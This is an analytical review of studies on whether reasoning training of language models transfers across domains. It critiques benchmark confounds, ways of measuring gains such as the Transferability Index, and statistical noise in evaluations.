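In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) present GURU, a collection of training questions. They took 3,000 questions from each of six domains (maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables) and trained Qwen base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each set separately. The simulation questions show a short program and ask for its output, or for an input that would produce a given output.

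Maths, code and science scores generally rose whichever domain the model was trained on. Logic, simulation and table scores mostly rose only after training on the same domain, although the larger model's table scores also rose modestly after training on other domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that Qwen had seen a lot of maths, code and science in its original training, so almost any further training could bring out abilities it already had, but that it had to learn the other three domains from examples.

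This is plausible, but they did not measure how much data from each domain Qwen had seen, and difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Even within maths and code, the easier benchmarks gained much more from training on other domains than the harder ones did. Scores on very hard tests such as ARC-AGI barely changed.

The answer format also differed between domains. Maths, science and table answers went in the same kind of box, logic answers went between special tags, and simulation answers went in a structured block of code. A model trained on maths would have practised the box but not the other two formats. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained each model until its scores levelled off so that it would learn to follow instructions, but it may still have followed them less well in a format it had never practised.

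On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out which person has which house, pet and so on, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of GURU scored 39.4 percent. Three published models of the same size, trained from the same family of base models mainly on maths or science, scored between 0.1 and 1 percent. Because the puzzles give credit for partly correct answers, even a grid filled in at random should usually score higher than that. Many of these models' answers were probably unreadable or unfinished, so the low scores are poor evidence that maths training fails to improve logic.

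The choice of questions within a domain can also change the result. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on harder maths problems, it scored 6.3 points higher on AMC than when trained on a mixture, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval. A researcher who tried only one of these sets might reach a different conclusion about how maths training affects code.

*When Domains Interact* gives a complete grid for a smaller model, the base version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which practised 5,000 questions from one domain in each run. The logic questions are all about an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth, and the puzzles are of 36 other types. The table shows the change in points from the start to the end of training:

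| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In the first column, training on maths raised the score by 25.7 points, and training on puzzles raised it by 18.2. If we treat the puzzle run as a makeshift control, only about 7.5 points of the maths gain depended on practising maths. A researcher who trained only on maths could attribute the whole gain to learning mathematics.

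The science column is less informative than it looks, because the model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing both before maths training (around 10 percent) and after it (19.6 percent). The 76.6-point gain in logic was measured on the same type of puzzle used in training, so the model may have mastered that puzzle without getting better at logic more broadly. A fairer test would include other kinds of logic problem.

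### The order of training

*When Domains Interact* also reports the effect of training a model on two domains in turn. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 percent on GPQA. Training on maths before science raised the score to 40.8 percent, but training on maths after science lowered it to 25.4 percent. The paper describes this drop as interference with scientific reasoning. Since 25.4 percent is almost exactly the guessing level, the model may instead have stopped choosing among the options properly. Reading some of its answers would help show which explanation is right.

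Average scores varied even more with training order when the model trained on three domains in turn. Training on logic, then maths, then science gave an average of 70.0 percent across the three tests, while the reverse order gave 56.3 percent. With the reverse order, the model scored only 63.8 percent on logic, compared with 88.1 percent after training on logic alone, so earlier training can make later training less effective.

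In any transfer study that starts from a model with a long training history, the earlier training can affect the result. An effect that seems to come from maths training alone may occur only when maths training follows a lot of science training. Researchers could check by repeating the run from an earlier version of the model.

Mixing the domains removes the need to choose an order, and it produced the best average in this experiment, 71.9 percent. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that an even mixture of six domains beat every single-domain run on every test. In the GURU experiments, the mixture did about as well as single-domain training or better, but it contained 18,000 questions instead of 3,000. That comparison shows that the extra domains did little harm, but it doesn't show that mixing makes more efficient use of the same number of questions.

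### Surprising transfer in Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski and colleagues found larger and more surprising transfer. They trained copies of an instruction-tuned, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one category of puzzle. Training on algorithm puzzles raised the algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 percent (the 29-point gain mentioned earlier) and the geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 percent. Training on logic puzzles raised the score on cognition (pattern-spotting) puzzles by 13.3 points.

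Stojanovski and colleagues report results for 16 of the 29 cells in their table that pair training on one category with testing on another. Thirteen of the 16 results are positive. The negative ones include small drops on ARC puzzles after training on algebra and after training on games. Because the other 13 cells are empty, the average of the reported results might not represent transfer between these categories.

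Stojanovski and colleagues found that training on games raised a model's algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the model made little progress on the games during training. When they trained a model on some games and tested it on one it had not practised, its score rose only from 0 to 3.3 percent. The model learned too little about games for that knowledge to explain most of the gain in algebra. More likely, the training changed how the model approached or presented its answers. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, which may have contributed, although the test scores counted only accuracy.

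### Imitating answers or finding them

The studies above all used reinforcement learning, but developers also teach reasoning through SFT. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same set of about 47,000 maths questions. One copy learned through RLVR. Two others learned through SFT on correct answers from a larger Qwen model, which wrote a long stretch of thinking before its answers for one copy but not for the other.

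The table gives average scores. It separates the planning benchmark, ACPBench, from the other three reasoning tests, which cover science, code and healthcare.

| | Maths | Other reasoning | ACPBench | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 36.6 | 10.7 | 45.7 |
| SFT with long thinking | 49.8 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 21.1 |
| SFT without it | 32.3 | 35.7 | 69.3 | 29.0 |
| RLVR | 53.8 | 46.2 | 65.4 | 53.2 |

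All three methods raised the ACPBench score by more than 54 points, including the SFT run that barely improved maths. The starting model probably had trouble giving answers in the expected form. When we leave ACPBench out, SFT hardly changed the other reasoning scores, while RLVR raised them by 9.5 points. This makes the contrast between the methods clearer than it is in the paper, which includes ACPBench in the average. (The paper gives the RLVR model's average on all four reasoning tests as 60.0, but its individual scores average 51.0.)

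The SFT models got much worse on the non-reasoning tests, which include following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Huan and colleagues found that SFT also changed the model's choice of words far more than RLVR did, even on tasks unrelated to maths. For instance, an SFT model asked to write a resignation email produced many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a maths solution.

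The 2025 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. But the two methods also used different training answers. In RLVR, the model learns from its own attempts, called on-policy training, while in this SFT it learned from another model's answers. The version for the 2026 ICML conference reports further experiments and concludes that the difference comes from on-policy training, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. This conclusion is more useful because a developer could get the benefit by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers.

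Two other comparisons give RLVR some support. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, the starting model scored 83 percent on GSM8K. SFT on other mathematical material left it at 82 percent, and adding RLVR raised it to 88 percent. GSM8K is fairly close to the training material, but better formatting is unlikely to explain the gain because the starting model already formatted its answers correctly. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) split reasoning into five skills, such as calculation and listing every case, and found that RLVR on maths preserved a more even balance of skills than SFT did. They also report that both kinds of maths training transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks, which is less encouraging than the 7.5-point gain in the table.

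### Why the studies disagree

The main experiments differ in what they started from and how much training they gave:

| Study | Starting model | Training questions per domain | Main gains outside the source domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5B, already trained to reason | 40,000 | Small, mostly from maths to code |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues | 7B and 32B base models | 3,000 | Maths, code and science |
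| *When Domains Interact* | 4B base model | 5,000 | Maths, and to some extent science |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | 3B, follows instructions | Generated by programs | Algebra, geometry and several others |
| Huan and colleagues | 14B base model | About 47,000, maths only | Most other tests, with RLVR |

The starting model probably explains the most. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked answers and scored 84 percent on MATH-500. That earlier training had probably already brought out most of the maths ability that an arbitrary training run can. The base model in *When Domains Interact* started at around 40 percent on the same test, so it had far more to gain from learning to use what it knew.

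The effect of model size is harder to assess because nobody has varied size over a wide range while keeping everything else the same. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't transfer better, but they compared only a few families of published models, and in one family the larger version came from a different starting model.

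The interpretation also depends on how we define a domain, as it did for the algebra gain in Reasoning Gym. If we counted predicting a program's output as part of code, the GURU results would show that training on writing code does little to improve performance on another code task.

Hu and colleagues tried to base their grouping on evidence. They had one model label each step of another model's answers, using labels such as planning and checking, then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains. Maths and code were the most alike, with a difference of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for maths and knowledge and 0.69 for code and knowledge. This fits the idea that gains spread between similar domains. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why maths training improved code while code training didn't improve maths.

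The studies all use Qwen models in their main experiments, which is a shared weakness. Qwen2.5 had memorised many MATH-500 answers and improved on that test even with random rewards. A gain on MATH-500 after training on puzzles or science is therefore very weak evidence of transfer.

### Bringing out an ability or transferring one

These results leave open two explanations for why a model improves at contract law after maths training. It may have learned something from the maths problems that it now applies to contracts, or it may already have been able to reason about contracts and the training made it do so more reliably. In the second case, the training is like the hint Gick and Holyoak gave to students who already knew the story they needed.

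Maths training could make a model more useful to a lawyer either by bringing out abilities the model already has or by teaching it a new general skill, but these explanations lead to different predictions. In the first case, the training should help most in domains the model already knows well, and more of it should soon stop helping. In the second, it could also help in domains that were rare in the original training.

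The irrelevant run is one way to tell them apart. If sorting made-up words raises the contract score as much as maths does, the model must already have had what it needed. Another is to let the starting model try each question many times. A measure called pass@k gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

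$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that has a 3 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 86 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60 percent, the training has mostly made a rare success common. If the starting model fails in thousands of attempts and the trained model succeeds regularly, the training probably added an ability the starting model lacked.

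Cheng, Hao and colleagues applied this measure to their models trained on all six domains. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts per problem, which suggests that training had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. On zebra puzzles, which were part of the training, the trained models stayed ahead, so they may have learned something new. This is evidence that RLVR can teach a skill, but it doesn't show that the skill transfers to other domains. The results also depended on the model's size and on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers.

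Pass@k doesn't work for multiple-choice tests like the researcher's contract questions. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. She would need open-ended questions, such as one that asks for the number of the clause that prevents a cancellation.

A stronger test would teach the model something it could not have known before. Suppose a researcher writes timetable puzzles in which some conditions conflict, and the instructions say to settle conflicts by "the Tarn rule" without explaining it. She trains one copy of the model on answers that always follow the condition with the earlier date, and a second copy on answers that always follow the one with the later date. She then gives both copies contracts that contain conflicting clauses and also mention the Tarn rule.

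If each copy settles the conflicts by its own version of the rule, it has transferred something it learned from the puzzles, since the starting model can't have had the rule already and both copies practised the same format for the same time. If both copies choose at random, they have learned a rule for timetables only. Success would show that this kind of training can carry a new rule from one domain to another, but not how much of the gain from ordinary maths training comes from such transfer.

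### From small models to the strongest systems

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. The training runs are also short and cover one domain at a time, while the developers of the strongest systems train on many domains for much longer. *Where and What to Reward?* notes that its experiments cover only single answers of limited length, not long tasks that take many steps.

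It isn't clear which way this should change the results. A larger model has learned more from its original text, so further training may have more to bring out. There are hints of this in the GURU experiments, where the 32-billion-parameter model gained more on tables and its advantage on AIME did not disappear with repeated attempts. But a leading system has already had so much training in reasoning that there may be little left to bring out, as with the model Hu and colleagues used. Many benchmarks are also too easy for such a system to show a gain. Hu and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 100 percent on AIME 2025.

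So the sizes of the gains in these grids and the lists of domains that benefit are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Such experiments can probably mislead in the same ways with larger models, because those models can also learn a format or depend on the order of their training. When a leading system improves on its predecessor, the gain is even harder to interpret than a difference between published models, because outsiders don't know what either system was trained on.

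The developers could run a much better test by taking one version of a leading model before its final training, making several copies, and replacing a different domain in each copy's training with the same amount of irrelevant material. If leaving out maths lowered the law score, the maths training must have been contributing to it. This would test transfer in the conditions that matter most, but it would require several large training runs.

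## Putting a number on transfer

Suppose maths training raises a model's score on a physics test from 50 to 60 percent and its score on a law test from 90 to 93 percent. The physics gain is more than three times as large in percentage points, but the two gains are almost equal in log-odds, a standard measure that gives each point more weight as a score approaches 100 percent. A claim that training transfers better to one domain than to another can therefore depend on the measure.

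### Four ways to express a gain

Let $s$ be the score before training and $e$ the score after it, both as fractions. There are four main measures:

- The gain in percentage points, $100(e-s)$.
- The relative gain, $(e-s)/s$, which compares the gain with the starting score.
- The odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a score of 60 percent means odds of 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds after training divided by the odds before.
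- The transfer ratio, which is the gain on the target divided by the gain on the source.

The first three can rank the same results differently. In each row of this table, training raises the odds by half:

| Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 43% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 3% | 1.5 |

The middle row has the largest gain in points and the top row has the largest relative gain.

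Each measure rests on an assumption about what counts as an equal improvement. Percentage points count every extra correct answer equally, which suits someone who wants to know how many more questions the model will get right. Relative gain is based on the assumption that training multiplies the success rate by the same factor at every starting score, which can't be true in general because a model that scores 80 percent can't double its score. Relative gain also depends on whether we count right answers or wrong ones. A rise from 90 to 95 percent increases right answers by only about 6 percent but halves wrong ones.

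The odds ratio avoids this problem, because halving the odds of a wrong answer is the same as doubling the odds of a right one. It fits a simple model of testing in which the chance $p$ of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability $a$ and the question's difficulty $d$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

If training raises $a$ by 0.405, the odds of a correct answer rise by half on every question, whatever its difficulty. The odds calculated from the score on a whole test can rise by much less. Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of answering each question correctly in the easy half of a test and a 1 percent chance in the hard half, so its expected score is 50 percent. Raising the odds by half on every question would raise that score only to 50.4 percent, an odds ratio of 1.02 for the whole test.

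No scale is right for every purpose, but some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If two models start with the same score on the same test, the one with the higher final score has gained more by all of the first three measures. This is another reason to read a transfer grid one column at a time. To compare two target domains, a researcher can choose questions so that the starting model scores about the same in both. The first three measures will then show the larger gain in the same domain, if guessing gives the same score on both tests.

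### Allowing for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, part of the starting score comes from luck. If guessing gives a score of $g$, a common correction replaces a score $s$ with $(s-g)/(1-g)$, which estimates the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. It assumes that the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer.

Correcting for guessing can change a comparison considerably. When Huan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on maths with RLVR, its score rose from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on the science test GPQA and from 29.7 to 40.6 percent on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Before the correction, the relative gains are almost identical, at 35 and 37 percent. But GPQA has four options per question, so guessing alone would score about 25 percent, whereas it would score almost nothing on LiveCodeBench. After the correction, the GPQA score rises from 23.5 to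 43.6 percent, a relative gain of 86 percent, while the gain on LiveCodeBench barely changes.

A score below the guessing level becomes negative after the correction, and no formula can then recover what the model knows.

### Dividing by the gain on the source

The transfer ratio is attractive because it accounts for how well the training worked. If one model gains 20 points in maths and 6 in law, and another gains 5 in maths and 3 in law, the second gains less in law overall but more per point gained in maths.

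The trouble starts when the source gain is small or negative. The three maths-only models in Hu and colleagues' comparison of published models show the problem:

| Change in maths | Change in other domains | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| +5.4 | +1.7 | +31% |
| +4.3 | −1.3 | −30% |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | +50% |

The model with the best ratio got worse at everything.

The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. In the invented grid for the contract-law example, maths training raised the maths score by 20 points and the contract score by 6, for a ratio of 30 percent. The copy trained on irrelevant material is the fairer baseline, and against it the gains were 16 and 1 points, for a ratio of 6 percent.

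Research on transfer between languages faces a related problem. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* argues that existing measures do not separate better transfer from greater accuracy in the source language, and proposes a score that adjusts for hardness.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues use a version of the transfer ratio that they call the Transferability Index. They first work out the relative gain on each benchmark, then average these gains within a group of benchmarks:

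$$\Delta R_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{start}}}{R_b^{\text{start}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of benchmarks in the group and $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. The index is the target group's average as a percentage of the maths average:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{target}}}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}$$

They count any value above zero as positive transfer.

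The first column of this table gives the index, as it appeared in July 2025, for other reasoning tasks in the paper's RLVR and SFT experiment with a Qwen base model. The remaining columns give the results of applying the formula to scores from the same paper.

| | Published index | Maths gain | Other reasoning gain | Recalculated index | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with long thinking | +68.6 | 157% | 135% | +85.7 | −0.5 |
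| SFT without it | +741.5 | 18% | 134% | +741.5 | −24.9 |
| RLVR | +79.6 | 176% | 148% | +83.9 | +15.0 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that RLVR transfers better than SFT, yet SFT without long thinking has by far the highest index. Almost all of its gain on other reasoning comes from the planning benchmark ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 percent, a relative gain of 548 percent. On the other three benchmarks, the relative changes were +14, −21 and −7 percent.

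This model's index is so much higher than the others' partly because its gain in maths was small. Dividing 134 by 18 gives a much larger number than dividing 148 by 176, even though the RLVR model improved more in both groups. ACPBench alone does not explain the difference, because all three models improved on it by similar amounts.

Without ACPBench, the index for SFT without long thinking falls from +741.5 to about −25. Leaving out any one of the other three benchmarks instead raises it to between 960 and 1,030. Dropping a benchmark after seeing the results is risky because a researcher could do so to get the answer she wants, but there is a good reason to drop ACPBench. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, and a score of 10.7 percent is below the guessing level for any test with nine or fewer options, which suggests a format problem.

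The recalculation also shows that the published column mixes two scales. Only the figure of +741.5 follows the formula. The other two match a simpler calculation, in which one adds up the gains in points for each group and divides one total by the other. For RLVR, this is 83.3 divided by 104.7, or 79.6 percent. The published figures put RLVR ahead of SFT with long thinking, but the formula puts it slightly behind. (The paper's mistaken average for the RLVR model has no effect on the index.)

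The three benchmarks other than ACPBench still suggest that the conclusion about RLVR is correct. The next table gives the average change on these three by three measures. The last column is a geometric mean, so a doubling and a halving of the odds cancel out.

| | Points | Relative gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with long thinking | +0.9 | −1% | 1.00 |
| SFT without it | −0.9 | −4% | 0.94 |
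| RLVR | +9.5 | +26% | 1.49 |

RLVR is clearly ahead on every scale. For SFT with long thinking, even the direction of the change depends on the measure.

A second pair of models started from the same base model and were trained on questions from many subjects, including chemistry and business. Without ACPBench, the index is about +32 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and −9 for the SFT model. This is weaker evidence about transfer from maths because the training wasn't limited to maths, but the difference is in the same direction. In the 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues still report that models trained with reinforcement learning transfer better.

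### When a high index means no gain

The index for non-reasoning tasks has similar problems. SFT with long thinking lowered the average score on these tasks by about 25 points and gave an index of −41. SFT without long thinking lowered the average by about 17 points but gave an index of −250, because that model also gained less in maths.

For the RLVR model, the non-reasoning index is +29.3. Most of this comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2 percent. Without CoQA the index is +4.6. The model also improved modestly on the other three tests, by an average of four points.

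The most misleading values come from published models that scored close to zero before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest non-reasoning index of all the published models that Huan and colleagues list, at +104.5. Its scores were:

| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.3% | 1.3% | +333% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.8% | 38.3% | −1% |
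| IFEval (following instructions) | 30.7% | 28.9% | −6% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 1.1% | 2.1% | +91% |

The model's average score fell slightly, from 17.7 to 17.6 percent. Its high index came from CoQA, where it went from three correct answers in a thousand to thirteen and still gave wrong or unreadable answers to nearly all the questions. A Llama model trained in a similar way has an index of +76.1, although its average score on the four tests did not change.

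The same small Qwen model scored zero on both AIME contests before training, so its relative gain on them is undefined. The published index matches a calculation that leaves both contests out of the maths average. That may be the only practical choice, but the index then covers four maths benchmarks for some models and two for others.

A ratio also doesn't show how much a model improved. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained an average of 21.6 points on the other reasoning tasks and SimpleRL-7B gained 0.8, yet their indices are 15.8 and 10.0. The larger model's index is low because its relative gain in maths was very large, partly due to its starting score of only 3.7 percent on AIME 2025. Someone choosing a model for science or programming would care much more about the 21.6 points than about its index.

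### Averaging over benchmarks

Any average over several benchmarks involves a decision about how much each one counts. Take the gains of two of Huan and colleagues' models on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, and the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, which have 30 each:

| Kind of average | SFT without long thinking | RLVR | RLVR gain divided by SFT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, every question counts equally | 15.4 | 28.3 | 1.8 |
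| Points, every benchmark counts equally | 7.8 | 32.9 | 4.2 |
| Relative gain, every benchmark counts equally | 30% | 227% | 7.5 |

MATH-500 makes up almost nine tenths of the average if every question counts equally, but if every benchmark does, two thirds of the average comes from the two contests, which have only 60 questions between them. Averaging relative gains adds an unintended weighting, because the benchmarks with the lowest starting scores can contribute the largest gains.

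This affects the Transferability Index through the maths average as well as the target average. The two AIME contests account for about 90 percent of the RLVR model's relative gain in maths, and the starting model solved only about seven of their 60 problems on average. If the starting model had solved one more problem in each contest and every other score had stayed the same, the RLVR model would have appeared to transfer better to science and programming, with an index for other reasoning of 116 instead of 84.

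ACPBench would still dominate an average of odds ratios, because the odds of a correct answer on it rose about sixteenfold with RLVR and eighteenfold or more with SFT. A median is less sensitive to one extreme result, but with only three or four benchmarks it can stay the same even when performance on one of them really changes.

A researcher can reduce the arbitrariness by averaging within each domain first and then across domains, so that a domain doesn't count for more because it has more benchmarks. She should choose the weights before she sees the results. She should also recalculate the average with each benchmark left out in turn, as with ACPBench above, and report any benchmark whose removal changes the conclusion.

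### What to report

The safest summary is a table of the scores themselves. For the contract-law example, using the scores in the invented grid and assuming that only the contract test is multiple-choice, it could look like this:

| | Maths (source) | Physics | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing level | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Starting model | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| After irrelevant training | 54% | 43% | 65% |
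| After maths training | 70% | 48% | 66% |
| Maths compared with irrelevant training: points | +16 | +5 | +1 |
| Maths compared with irrelevant training: odds ratio | 1.99 | 1.22 | 1.05 |

The researcher reports the source gain alongside the target gains, so readers can see that the maths training worked without having to divide by the source gain. Physics improved more than contract law whether the gains are measured in points or odds ratios. If the two measures had given different orders, the researcher should have said that the order depends on the scale. She should also report the number of questions in each test, so readers can calculate their own averages and judge how much of a one-point gain could be chance.

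A researcher who publishes a transfer ratio alongside the raw scores should give it only where the source gain is clearly positive, and should state the scale and baseline. Readers can't use a ratio to recover the raw scores, from which they could calculate any of these measures. The errors in the Transferability Index were found only because Huan and colleagues published every model's score on every benchmark.

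## Telling transfer from chance variation

Suppose the contract test has 100 questions, and the model answers 60 correctly before maths training and 66 after it. Another 100 questions, written by the same lawyers to the same standard, would have given somewhat different scores even if the training had changed nothing. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is

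$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | ±18 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±10 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 |

A benchmark score's margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. About 95 percent of the time, the score will be within that margin of the model's true average, which is what it would average over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so a model that scores 50 percent on one could easily have a true average of 35 or 65 percent.

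The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If the two models had answered separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the six-point gain would be 6.8 points, larger than the gain.

### Comparing answers question by question

Both models answered the same questions, though, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. The researcher can therefore cancel much of the luck by comparing their answers to each question. If the model gets $b$ questions right only after training and $c$ questions right only before it, the standard error of the gain is

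$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose ten answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The standard error falls to 3.7 points, so the gain is 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would split 14 changed answers at least this unevenly about 18 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that probability is below 5 percent, which requires a gain of about two standard errors. With 500 questions and the same proportions of changed answers, the gain would be 3.6 standard errors and hard to attribute to the choice of questions.

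Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons whenever two models take the same test. He also warns about questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of one model's score. If the 100 contract questions are about 20 contracts, the researcher should likewise treat each contract as a group.

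### Why 16 attempts are not 16 questions

Researchers often ask a model each AIME question 16 times, which gives 480 answers. Extra attempts reduce the luck in how the model happens to answer, but they do nothing about the luck in which 30 questions the test contains. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With $K$ attempts per question, the standard error is

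$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{6K}\right)}$$

With 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per question, 5.6 with 16, and 5.3 with an unlimited number. Treating the 480 answers from 16 attempts as 480 different questions would give 2.3 points, which is far too small.

Repeated attempts are still worthwhile, especially in paired comparisons, which already remove much of the variation between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval's 164 questions, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points with neither pairing nor repeated attempts, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both.

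### Running the same test again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. In their main results table, the standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and usually below 2 on MATH-500. They also describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but those figures may be the gap between a model's best and worst runs. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests. They also found that moving a model to different hardware could change its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, so the trained and untrained models should run on the same machines.

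They then retested several models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning from the same small DeepSeek model, and concluded that most had not improved significantly, partly because the trained models' scores fall within the range of the starting model's separate runs. This test is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. By their own figures, STILL-3, one of the models they dismiss, gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024 with a standard error of 2.3, so it probably got better at those 30 problems. On AIME 2025 it gained only 1.7 points with a standard error of 2.6, so there is little evidence that it got better at contest maths in general.

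Hochlehnert and colleagues report larger gains for models trained from base models. Wang and Heckel point out that base models may have scored badly at first because the tests were unfamiliar.

Later work found similar variation. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) repeated each test eight times and reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on its other benchmarks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation.

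### Training the same model again

A transfer study also has to allow for chance variation in training. The random seed affects the order of the training questions and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model tries. Testing one trained model many times can't show how much the results would differ with a second training run.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model three times to reason in Greek, using the same data and settings. Its scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured in single runs from changing the data or the training recipe. In the low-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others. Much of the gap in scores may therefore reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

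Chance differences between training runs can affect scores in the target domain much more than in the source domain. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six training runs of a speech recognition model. Their error rates differed by 0.04 points on recordings like those in the training data, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. If reasoning models behave similarly, two runs with nearly identical maths scores may differ much more in their law scores.

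A significance test on a single run doesn't account for variation between training runs. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward changed one measure of the model's behaviour by +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each change was statistically significant on its own, even though one was in the opposite direction from the other two. Wang explains that the usual calculation fails here because it treats chance variation on each question as independent, when one training seed can make a model better or worse on many questions at once.

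The remedy is to repeat the training and treat each run as one observation. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two training methods using three seeds. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.64 to 4.65. Three runs were enough to exclude zero because the lead varied little between seeds. The interval accounts for variation between training runs, as measured on a fixed set of 14 benchmarks, but not for the choice of benchmarks.

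### Counting models instead of answers

The same question of what to count affects Hu and colleagues' comparison of 18 published models. The average change in score was 6.1 points better in the domains the models had been trained on than in the others. To judge whether this pattern is general, we can treat each model as one observation and see how much the difference varies from model to model.

The published table lists the difference for Thespis-Llama, the ninth model, as −2.13, which is wrong. The model lost 26.01 points in its training domain and 4.73 elsewhere, so the difference is −21.28. The published average uses the correct value.

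| Unit of analysis | Number | Average difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 18 | 6.1 | 4.0 | −2.4 to 14.5 |
| Starting models | 12 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6.6 to 16.7 |

The results from the 18 models are consistent with both a large advantage for the training domain and no advantage. The median difference is about 2.5 points. A few extreme models, including one with a difference of 53 points, pull the average higher. Two others, with differences of 33 and 24 points, had very low scores on TabFact or PubMedQA that looked more like a format problem than poor reasoning.

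The first row of the table overstates the evidence because the models are not independent. Five of them came from the same small DeepSeek model and three from the same Llama model, so they may share strengths and weaknesses. The second row averages the results for each starting model, then compares those averages.

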